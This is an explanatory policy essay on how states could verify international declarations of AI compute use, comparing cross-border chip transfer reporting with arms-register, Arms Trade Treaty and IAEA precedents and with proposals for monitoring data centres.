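# Verifying international declarations of AI compute use from cross-border transfer records

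## What is declared, what crosses a border and what stays at home

In an international declaration of AI compute use, one state tells others what AI chips it holds, where they came from, or what anyone has run on them. Researchers who study agreements on AI pay close attention to chips because training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised processors, often for months. Processors are also physical goods that somebody has to make, ship and install, which makes them much easier to count than data or algorithms.

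Suppose a government declares that nobody on its territory trained a model above an agreed size last year. It has also agreed to exchange reports with other governments on the AI chips that cross their borders, but to nothing more. The other governments can count the chips that entered and left the country, but they cannot see the logs of its data centres.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a similar case, a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a specified quantity of computation. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would generate tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access when the evidence pointed to a breach. In the case above, verifiers have neither the records nor the access, and they know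 only about the part of the chip inventory that crossed a border.

### Chips, capacity and operations

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, and operators usually install these chips by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" can mean either the chips' capacity, which is the number of operations they could perform each second, or the number of operations they actually performed, for example over one training run. Specialists confuse the two as well. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the European Union's threshold for AI models with "systemic risk", 10^25 operations, as a figure per second, when it is a total over a model's whole training. The difference matters here because a shipping record can only provide evidence of capacity, while the declaration in the opening case is about a total.

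The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on AI chips, measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (how many binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles). Nvidia's H100, which the company launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

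1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses lower-precision numbers. The H100 performs about half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so the product is about the same. For a group of chips, BIS adds up the individual figures to get "aggregate TPP". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP, the licensing threshold in the US remote-access rule of November 2026, corresponds to about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives a similar figure, just under 760.

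TPP does not measure how much work a chip has done. A chip stored in a warehouse has the same TPP as one that has trained models continuously since delivery. At its 8-bit peak, a single H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about six days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the peak. The same 10,000 chips could also have spent the whole year running a film recommendation service instead of training a model.

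### Four things a state can declare

A declaration may cover a shipment of hardware, a country's stock of it, computing capacity rented across a border, or how compute is used. Different records are relevant to each, and different people hold them.

| Object of the declaration | Example | Records that bear on it | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | "We exported 8,000 AI chips to country B in March" | Export licences, customs entries, invoices | The companies at both ends, and the customs and licensing agencies of both states |
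| National stock | "We hold 300,000 AI chips" | Past shipments, factory output, data-centre inventories, records of scrapped hardware | Customs agencies for chips that crossed the border, chip makers and data-centre operators for the rest |
| Rented capacity | "Our companies rented 12 million TPP abroad" | Rental contracts, bills, checks on customers' identity | Cloud companies and data-centre operators, mostly in the country where the chips stand |
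| Use | "No training run exceeded 10^25 operations" | Deployment records: which chips a data centre has installed, who uses them and for what work | Data-centre operators, cloud companies and AI developers |

Of the four, only a shipment ordinarily leaves records with two governments. Records of a stock or a use are mostly kept inside one country, often by private companies that the government has never asked to share them.

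A government may know little about who uses the data centres on its territory, as in Malaysia. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that companies planning data centres there would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the category that includes most AI chips) they bring in. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reproduces his reply to a newspaper that his ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. An analyst in the same article, Royce Tan of MBSB Research, found this understandable because nobody had previously required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Colocation firms, which provide the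 physical infrastructure for other people's machines, may also know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

A government in that position could not make a reliable declaration of use, and it might struggle with a declaration of stock as well. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports Tom's Hardware's observation that the minister did not say whether operators would have to disclose the models and serial numbers of their GPUs. Without the models, the government cannot convert a count of GPUs into TPP.

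Foreign governments see even less. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of one another's computing, so satellite images and intelligence work are of limited use beyond showing the broad shape of investment in chips and power. They rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The second rating depends on the inspected state cooperating, and in the opening case that state cooperates only on what crosses its border.

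### When a chip moves, and when only its user changes

A transfer is the movement of chips, or of servers that contain them, from one country to another. It includes re-export, in which a country that has received the hardware sends it on to a third. In US law, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers a shipment of a controlled item "from one foreign country to another foreign country", where "foreign" means outside the United States. Johari said, for example, that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. The original exporter's records would still list those GPUs as being in Malaysia unless somebody reported the re-export.

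The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an "in-country transfer" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. This is not a transfer in the sense just given, since the hardware need not move. If a data centre abroad reassigned a cluster of controlled chips from a local bank to a weapons laboratory in the same country, both the end user and the end use would change, but customs would have nothing to record.

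In remote access, a user runs work over a network on chips that stay in another country, usually by renting them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the ordinary meaning of the term in much the same way and notes that the American rule on the subject does not define it. Remote access makes the wording of the declaration in the opening case important, because "Nobody on our territory trained such a model" could be true of a country whose companies trained one in a data centre abroad.

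### From the designer to the cloud customer

Several companies handle an AI chip before anyone uses it. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chip. A packager joins the processor to memory chips and seals them into one component. A server maker builds several of these components into a machine, a data centre operator installs the machines, and a cloud customer rents time on them.

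Chip designs normally cross a border between designer and foundry, but as files. The hardware usually first crosses a border between the packager and the server maker, then another between the server maker and the data centre. The same chip can therefore appear in trade records twice, once as a component and once inside a server, and a total that doesn't separate the two forms will count some chips twice. US export controls use separate codes for them, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists both among the items that the latest rule covers.

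Only data travels between the data centre and the cloud customer. A chip that a country makes, packages and installs at home never crosses a border, so even a perfect exchange of transfer reports would leave it out.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

Verifying a declaration means comparing it with independent evidence, which takes effort to obtain. If one ministry compiles both the declaration and the customs figures behind it, agreement between the two proves only that the ministry is consistent. The exporting country's figures are stronger evidence because a different government, with different interests, collects them.

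A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something in it is false, or incomplete, meaning that it omits something the country had to state. Suppose country A declares that it imported 10,000 AI chips from country B and carried out two training runs, both under the agreed size. B's export figures also show 10,000 chips, and outside experts who read the logs of the two runs find them as described, so the declaration is correct. If A also received 4,000 chips through country C, or ran a third training job in a data centre it never listed, the declaration is still correct but incomplete. The two terms come from nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material.

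Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work in nearly the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Verifiers would have to establish that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they would have to account for everything that known data centres do and make sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Transfer reports help mainly with finding hidden chips. If 4,000 chips entered the country and no declared site has them, other governments with a list of declared sites have a reason to ask where the chips went. The reports contain no information about the work done inside a known data centre.

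The declaration in the opening case, "We trained no model above this size", is hard to verify because it is a negative claim about every training run. Confirming it requires confirming that no run is missing from the list behind it. A declaration that two particular runs stayed under the limit would be far easier to check but would tell other governments much less.

### Rules in force in December 2026

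The binding rules on movements of AI chips are national. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The newest US rule, of 19 November 2026, extends licensing to remote access, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Malaysia has controlled the movement of US-origin AI chips since 2025.

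Such rules do produce records. For example, some suppliers must now send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale. But these reports come from companies, and the government agency has no obligation to share them with other states.

No known treaty obliges states to declare their compute to one another. The nearest recent text is the San Francisco Declaration, announced by the State Department on 15 November 2026. The United States signed it with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Neither China nor Taiwan signed it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a shared framework for supply-chain security, with joint work against theft and smuggling, but mentions no duty to report chips or their use. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that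 month and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Any agreement to declare compute would therefore start almost from nothing, and the main disagreement is over how far into a country the checks should reach. Under transfer reporting alone, states would exchange records of the chips and servers that cross their borders and keep everything at home closed to inspection, in the hope that governments will accept a modest duty sooner than an intrusive one. Supporters of domestic monitoring answer that a declaration about use needs evidence about use. They would have outsiders check what a country makes, holds and runs, under limits that protect its secrets. Others would check chips and sites from a distance. For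 US export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes estimating a chip's location from the delay in its replies to trusted servers.

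## The case for reporting transfers only

States already report part of their arms trade to one another. Every year since 1993, governments have sent the United Nations figures on the tanks, warships and other major weapons they import and export. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) have had a legal duty to file similar reports since 2016. Neither arrangement requires a state to open its arms factories or barracks to anyone. The officials and researchers who defended these schemes were concerned with conventional weapons, so anyone who wants a similar scheme for AI chips has to borrow much of the argument from them.

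### Why stop at the border

A transfer has a sender and a receiver, and the government on each side can report it. Under *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the UN Register of Conventional Arms, states name the supplier when they report an import and the recipient when they report an export. An importer can therefore hide a purchase only if the exporter doesn't report it either. The same would hold for AI chips, though two honest reports of one shipment can still disagree. Exporters reporting to the Register also name the country of origin if the goods came from elsewhere, which would help with re-exports like those from Malaysia.

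Reporting transfers also works better when few countries export the goods. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article by Paul Holtom and Anna Mensah for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, cites an estimate that the 20 largest exporters account for 98 per cent of international arms transfers. All 20 had published information on their exports, so Holtom and Mensah expected the reports to give a good overview of the global flow. AI chips come from even fewer places, because their designers rely on TSMC in Taiwan. But Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and the General Assembly addressed its request for arms reports to member states, though a few non-members have reported anyway. Governments drafting a chip register would have to settle how Taiwan takes part, probably against objections from Beijing, or do without the most important export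 figures.

Governments are also used to controlling goods at their borders. The Assembly's 1991 resolution urged every state to have laws and procedures for arms transfers, and a later resolution, which prepared the ATT, affirmed that only states may regulate transfers inside their own territory. The United States and Malaysia already control the movement of AI chips, so this part of the case doesn't depend on an analogy with arms. To meet a reporting duty, officials would largely pass on what their licensing and customs files already contain, though this can be difficult. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), Paraguay told other parties that it had trouble combining data from different institutions and keeping its administrative and customs records consistent.

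Domestic records tend to be more sensitive than export records. An export report gives a type, a quantity and a destination, whereas a data centre's logs may show who its customers are and what they are building. The ATT's reporting article allows some secrecy even in reports on trade. A government that wanted AI deployment records would first have to release operators from confidentiality agreements like those Royce Tan described in Malaysia, and it might also have military users to protect.

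States may also accept a duty to report transfers now when they would refuse a broader one, and they can widen it once they are used to reporting. The General Assembly reasoned this way about arms in 1991, when it called the Register "a first step" and asked for a report on its "early expansion" to cover what states held and what they produced at home. No comparable record exists for AI chips, but the Register's 35-year history can be used to check whether a narrow duty expands over time.

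### The Register of Conventional Arms

The Register began with a study of transfers. According to the United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (September 1991), the General Assembly had asked in 1988 for advice from governmental experts on making the international trade in conventional arms more open, and on the illicit trade. The UN General Assembly's revised draft of *Transparency in armaments* (1991) then listed 28 sponsors, including the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Germany, all large arms producers.

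Some thought the draft did not go far enough. Amendments dated 14 November, in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991), would have listed production, stockpiles and transfers of arms technology alongside arms transfers in the Register's basic definition. They would also have had experts recommend ways to include weapons of mass destruction. But their wording on reporting was weaker, since the Assembly would have "invited" states to report, whereas the adopted text "calls upon" them to do so.

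The UN General Assembly adopted the narrower text on 9 December 1991. Its voting record shows 150 votes in favour, none against and two abstentions, which fits the claim that a limited duty is easy to agree on. But the resolution was not legally binding, so states could vote for it without committing to send any reports. It is hard to say how much of the support came from the narrow scope and how much from the freedom not to report.

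The Assembly chose seven categories of equipment:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery
- combat aircraft
- attack helicopters
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Physical thresholds defined most of the arms register's categories. For example, a battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and a warship had to displace at least 850 tonnes. A chip register could set a threshold in total processing performance (TPP), but its drafters would have to revise it more often because chip performance increases much faster than tank weight.

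For each category, states were to report how many items they had imported and exported in the previous calendar year. The first reports, covering 1992, were due by 30 April 1993. The Assembly only invited states to supply "available background information" on their military holdings and on "procurement through national production", meaning weapons that a state's forces buy from its own industry.

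### Importers report more than producers

Suppose one country buys 100 tanks abroad and its neighbour builds 100 at home. The first country reports 100 tanks to the Register, while the second reports none unless it volunteers the figure, although both armies have grown by the same amount. States that depend on imports can fairly object that such a register exposes them but not countries that make their own arms.

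Governments have discussed this since the 1991 resolution, which set a timetable of national views by April 1994, an expert group that year and a decision by the Assembly afterwards. According to UNIDIR, every expert group since 1994 has considered raising the status of reports on national production. The only change any of them recommended was a reference form, in 2022, for states that choose to report. Only four states had given such information for 2021.

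Holtom and Mensah, who advised the 2022 group, thought that giving production a higher status could help show that importers do not have to be more open than producers. But they doubted that it would do much for participation, because many states lack the staff and procedures to collect even their trade data. Another group of experts met for three weeks between December 2024 and May 2025, according to a schedule published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In its subsequent *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), UNODA still asks states "in a position to do so" to report holdings and national production "voluntarily".

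The Register's list of weapons has grown. States may now report small arms, and the category for combat aircraft includes armed drones. But 35 years of review have produced only a form for extending reports from a state's trade to its domestic stock. That is poor evidence for starting narrow in the hope of widening later, and a review date in the founding text evidently did not solve the problem.

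The imbalance would be different for AI chips. The great powers are mostly producers of arms, but even the United States relies heavily on Taiwanese manufacturing for AI chips, so a transfers-only agreement would reveal a good deal about American purchases. It would reveal less about China to the extent that China uses chips made at home. If a country replaced imports with its own chips, its reported purchases would fall even though its capacity might be growing. Malaysia, which buys its AI chips abroad, could not hide additions to its stock if every supplier reported.

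Producers can also avoid a report by moving work across the border. UNIDIR describes a shift in the arms trade towards licensed production, in which the buyer's own industry makes or assembles the weapon, so no finished weapon crosses a border and states report no transfer. A chip buyer could similarly import unpackaged processors and memory and join them at home. The drafters of a chip register could close this gap by listing components as well as finished chips and servers, but this would add paperwork and increase the risk of counting the same chip twice.

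### Who reports to the Register

In the early 2000s more than 120 states reported to the Register each year. By 2010 the number had fallen to 72, and by the end of August 2022 only 40 states, 21 per cent of UN members, had reported on their trade in 2021. UNIDIR warned that this would be the lowest figure in the Register's 30-year history unless it rose. Later in 2022 the UN General Assembly expressed concern at the low number of reports.

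*Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by a policy officer at the ATT Secretariat, lists 62 Register reports for 2021 plus three in a second count, and 68 plus four for 2025. The two counts apparently correspond to the Register's database and to reports posted on UNODA's website. Late reports explain some of the increase from the 40 counted in August 2022. A simpler procedure probably helped too. ATT parties can now let the secretariat forward their treaty report to the UN, and 41 of the 70 that had reported for 2025 did so.

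Even about 70 reports a year means that well under half of the UN's members report. The Register may still cover most of the trade, since a few exporters supply nearly all of it and their reports name the buyers. But when a buyer doesn't report, there is no second account to check the exporter's against. A chip register would have the same weakness if all exporters but only some importers reported. It could count shipments, but it couldn't check the exporter's report of a shipment if the importer hadn't filed one.

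### A legal duty under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), in force since December 2014, made reporting compulsory for its parties, which numbered 118 by August 2026. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains that Article 13(3) requires each party to report by 31 May on its "authorized or actual exports and imports" of conventional arms in the previous calendar year. The reports must cover small arms as well as the larger categories of weapons, but the article does not require parties to report production or holdings.

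States have considerable freedom in how they comply. They may report the exports they licensed or the weapons they delivered, and the two figures can differ. They may give quantities or financial values. They can share a report only with the secretariat and the other parties, and they "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information".

Nijs gives the following figures, as they stood in August 2026:

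| Year of the transfers | Reports due | Reports received | Share received | Share of received reports not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 8% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 22% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 34% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 30% |

The fall is less steep than it looks, partly because reports arrive late. The share for 2024 rose from 64 per cent in October 2025 to 69 per cent the following August. New parties without national control systems also lower the average. Among the 61 states that already had to report for 2015, the rate for 2024 was 83 per cent in March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting. Still, only 41 per cent of the reports for 2025 arrived on time, even though reporting is binding.

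Some of the missing reports would matter little for AI. Of the 41 states that Stohl and Bramlett counted as overdue in October 2025, 26 were among the world's least developed countries, small island states or both. Few of those 26 are likely to buy thousands of AI chips, although smugglers might route chips through a country that keeps no records. But France, a major arms exporter, was also overdue.

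Secrecy is a more serious problem, because states tend to withhold the information other governments most want. Of the 50 states with public reports for 2024, 15 indicated that they had withheld something. At least five of them withheld information about arms for Ukraine. The Netherlands left out the number of F-16s it had sent, and Poland omitted its donations entirely. The treaty allowed both omissions, which were understandable during a war. If a chip agreement had the same exemption, a state could leave out a shipment to a military data centre, and other governments might not learn whether it contained 50 chips or 50,000.

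Letting states report monetary values instead of quantities would further weaken chip reports. ATT parties introduced this option so that states could protect sensitive quantities without withholding the whole entry. But a reader of a chip report would need the chip model and the price paid to convert a value into a number of chips, and then into TPP. A chip agreement could drop this option and keep the rest of the ATT's format.

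China's record under the Arms Trade Treaty gives some support to the case for transfer reporting. China guards its military secrets closely, yet it has accepted a duty to report its arms trade. It has filed every report due, and its report for 2024 arrived on time. But none of its reports are public, and the United States isn't entitled to read them because it hasn't ratified the treaty. The treaty has therefore produced no exchange of reports between the two countries whose compute would matter most.

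### What the reports were meant to achieve

The General Assembly hoped in 1991 that more openness about arms would reduce "dangerous misperceptions" of other states' intentions, build trust and encourage restraint. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says governments can also use the information as an early warning, leaving time for diplomacy before a military build-up leads to a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the 1991 resolution does not oppose any transfers. Its drafters expected public pressure to restrain sales, since anyone could see who was selling what to whom.

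Some of this applies to AI chips. A government that fears a rival is importing 500,000 chips a year has less reason to worry if exporters it trusts report only 50,000. If the figure rises to 500,000 the next year, the government can ask why. But chip imports reveal less about military strength than weapons imports do. Importing 500 tanks makes a country's military stronger whatever it says about its plans, whereas a shipment of AI chips could serve either a weapons programme or a commercial laboratory.

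Reports on the arms-control timetable would also come too late to give early warning. A shipment that arrives on 2 January 2027 would appear in a report due on 31 May 2028, almost 17 months later. A company could install the chips, train a model and release it before other governments learned of the delivery. Drafters could shorten the interval, perhaps to a month, as in the reports some suppliers already send to BIS.

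Faster reporting would not help verify the declaration that no training run exceeded an agreed size. Even if every state reported every AI chip transfer within a day and all the reports agreed, other governments would know only which chips had crossed a border. Transfer records could help verify the declaration of a state that imported very few chips and made none, because it might lack the capacity for a forbidden run within its borders.

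Defenders of transfer reporting can answer that they never promised to verify use. They are right about the Register. The 1991 resolution sets no limit on what a state may buy and provides for no inspections, so there was no breach for the reports to expose, and it is unfair to call the Register a failure for not doing what it was never meant to do. Defenders can also argue that it is worth starting to record shipments early. If states later agree to check what happens inside data centres, inspectors will want to know how many chips should be there, and officials may find it difficult to reconstruct years of old deliveries.

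This reply makes the proposal workable by changing what states would declare. They would exchange figures on shipments, which another government can at least compare with its own, and leave declarations of use for a later agreement. That may be a reasonable compromise for governments mainly worried about a sudden build-up of imported chips. A government more concerned with what others train would be taking a considerable risk that the later agreement never comes, since the importers who wanted the arms register to cover production have been waiting since 1991.

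## The case for monitoring inside countries

The main argument for monitoring inside countries is that transfer records don't show what people run on AI chips in data centres, which determines whether the chips do any harm. Two countries that each import 10,000 chips would file the same transfer reports even if one ran a translation service on them and the other trained a model above the agreed size. The reports therefore can't show that either country kept to the agreement.

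Even an agreement that covers only shipments can depend on evidence of how the chips are used. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a deal to share AI chips, but only if the sender can accept the risk that the receiver will misuse them. They think the main limit on such deals is how convincingly the receiver can show that it is not using the chips against the sender's interests.

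Governments had a similar problem with nuclear trade. At first they inspected the goods they had sold to a country, and it took them about forty years to start looking for undeclared activities anywhere in it.

### From supplied reactors to whole countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957, according to *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. At first the agency's safeguards covered only particular goods. Under its 1965 rules, published as circular INFCIRC/66, a country that bought a reactor under safeguards let inspectors check that reactor, its fuel and any plutonium it produced. The inspectors could conclude that the country was using these items peacefully, but they couldn't tell whether the same was true of a reactor it had built itself and fuelled with its own uranium.

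A similar rule for AI would let inspectors follow exported chips into the buyer's data centres and check what ran on them. That goes well beyond transfer reporting. An exporting state could make such inspections a condition of sale without waiting for a treaty, but other governments would still learn nothing about chips that a country makes for itself.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has separate rules for exports and for what a state holds at home, evidently because its drafters did not think an export rule was enough. Under Article III.2, a party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce or process it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains that Article III.1 obliges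 those states to conclude a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA and accept its safeguards. These cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether imported or mined at home.

The agency published its model for comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, in 1972. A state with such an agreement keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports its stocks and any changes to them. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left, and inspectors measure what is there. Seals and cameras help them make sure nobody moves material between visits. The agency assumes that about 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so a shortfall of that size would be alarming. Inspectors could now conclude that a state had not diverted any of its declared material, wherever the material came from.

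IAEA inspectors learned little about material that a state had not declared, as became clear in Iraq in 1991. Iraq had joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. They reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha itself. In June 1991 one team photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq's declarations were broadly correct about its fuel but badly incomplete. Records of nuclear trade would probably not have exposed the programme either, because Iraq made much of the equipment itself and bought many of the parts as ordinary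 industrial goods.

INFCIRC/153 already legally covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, but inspectors lacked information and access. The IAEA's board tried to supply both with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts a protocol also tells the agency about its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the workshops where it makes enrichment equipment, and its exports of specialised equipment, which importers confirm if the agency asks. Inspectors can make short-notice visits to places with no declared material and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. With this evidence, the agency can conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, which it could not credibly do before.

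The agency's conclusions for 2025 still follow these steps. Most of the figures below come from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the agency's annual statement by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. The number of states with item-specific agreements was calculated by subtraction.

| Type of agreement | States | IAEA's conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities |
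| The same, but the agency is still looking into undeclared material and activities | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, without an Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive, with an old protocol for states with little nuclear material that limits checks | 11 | None |
| Comprehensive, Iran | 1 | None on the declared material that inspectors could not verify |
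| Item-specific (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offers by the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

These 190 states do not include North Korea, which has kept inspectors out since 2009. The IAEA counted 191 states with agreements in force in June 2025, probably because it included North Korea.

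Showing that a declaration is complete takes a long time even when inspectors can enter the country. Only 75 states received the IAEA's broadest conclusion for 2025, 28 years after the Additional Protocol appeared. The number was also 75 for 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, although one more state had a protocol in force by the end of 2025. Yet the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field inspections in 2025, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that it collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

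Inspectors can also lose access. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped all inspections in Iran because of the military conflict there. By June inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant, but the director general of the IAEA (2026) told its board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the declared material at the sites attacked a year earlier. That material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Monitoring data centres would carry the same risk, because if inspectors had to leave for a year, only the operator would have kept the logs for that period.

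### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, never had to accept Article III.1. They voluntarily offer selected facilities for IAEA inspection. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are therefore among the five countries that have accepted the least under the agency's system, and its inspections in Japan or Brazil are not evidence that either would open its data centres.

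Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, and that START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors could permanently monitor a plant's gates, weighing and sometimes X-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not go inside. China was not a party to either treaty. Monitoring the gates is also less useful at a data centre, because a missile has to leave its factory by truck or train, while a trained model can leave as a file or never leave.

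Nuclear material is also easier to identify than what a chip was used for. It is radioactive, and a few particles wiped up with a cloth can show years later how highly a plant enriched its uranium. A chip that trained a forbidden model last year is physically no different from one that ran a film recommendation system. Unless somebody recorded the work, an inspector could learn from the chip only what it was capable of. Power use and heat can show that a data centre is running, but a permitted job may use as much power as a forbidden one.

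AI inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, though. They can repeat part of a computation and compare the results to check whether the operator described it honestly, while nobody can repeat last year's uranium enrichment.

### What the AI proposals ask for

Researchers have worked out several schemes for monitoring compute inside countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods for goals such as locating AI chips and showing that nobody is using them for a large training run. Two overviews followed in 2025, one by Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND research institute, and the other, from Oxford, by Harack and colleagues. Scher and colleagues went furthest, writing a complete draft treaty.

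| Proposal | What states or operators declare | Who checks | What they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are, and a register of the jobs they run | International inspectors on site, and a verifier working in a data centre that all sides trust | Declared chips with chips counted; declared jobs with repeated samples and with the total hours available |
| Baker and colleagues | The models, data and code behind large uses of compute | Other states, using devices that all sides have examined, along with staff and intelligence sources | Declared jobs with network traffic, power use and repeated samples |
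| Harack and colleagues | Digital fingerprints of code, data and models, with the contents kept secret | The other states or an institution they set up, using a jointly secured data centre | Files submitted later with the original fingerprints, then the files with the rules |
| Scher and colleagues | All but the smallest clusters of chips, every transfer, and the code and data of medium-sized training runs | A new technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | Registers with chips found; declared jobs with measurements and repeated runs |

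The draft treaty would require much more than the others because the people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wrote it fear that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the 10^25 limit used as the example so far. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a state would submit the code and data in advance, and the run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing.

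Article V would require a state to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to list these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. Under Article VI, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, so a country could not escape the system by making its own chips, as it could under transfer reporting.

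Article VII provides for "continuous on-site verification" of how operators use their declared clusters. The methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared jobs. If the technical body still isn't sufficiently assured, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off. This lets the agreement work with immature technology, but operators lose the use of their chips whenever the technology can't provide enough assurance.

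Scher and colleagues point to domestic precedents for inspectors who stay on site. The US nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors in each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present. But these inspectors work for the government that licenses the business, so the precedents are weak evidence that a government would accept foreign inspectors.

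An agreement with a higher limit could be less intrusive. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, assuming they run at half their peak 8-bit speed. At the same rate, 160 H100s would need two years to reach 10^25, so an agreement with that limit could leave many more small clusters unmonitored. This works only if operators can't combine those clusters. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. For a similar reason, Scher and Thiergart think states may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

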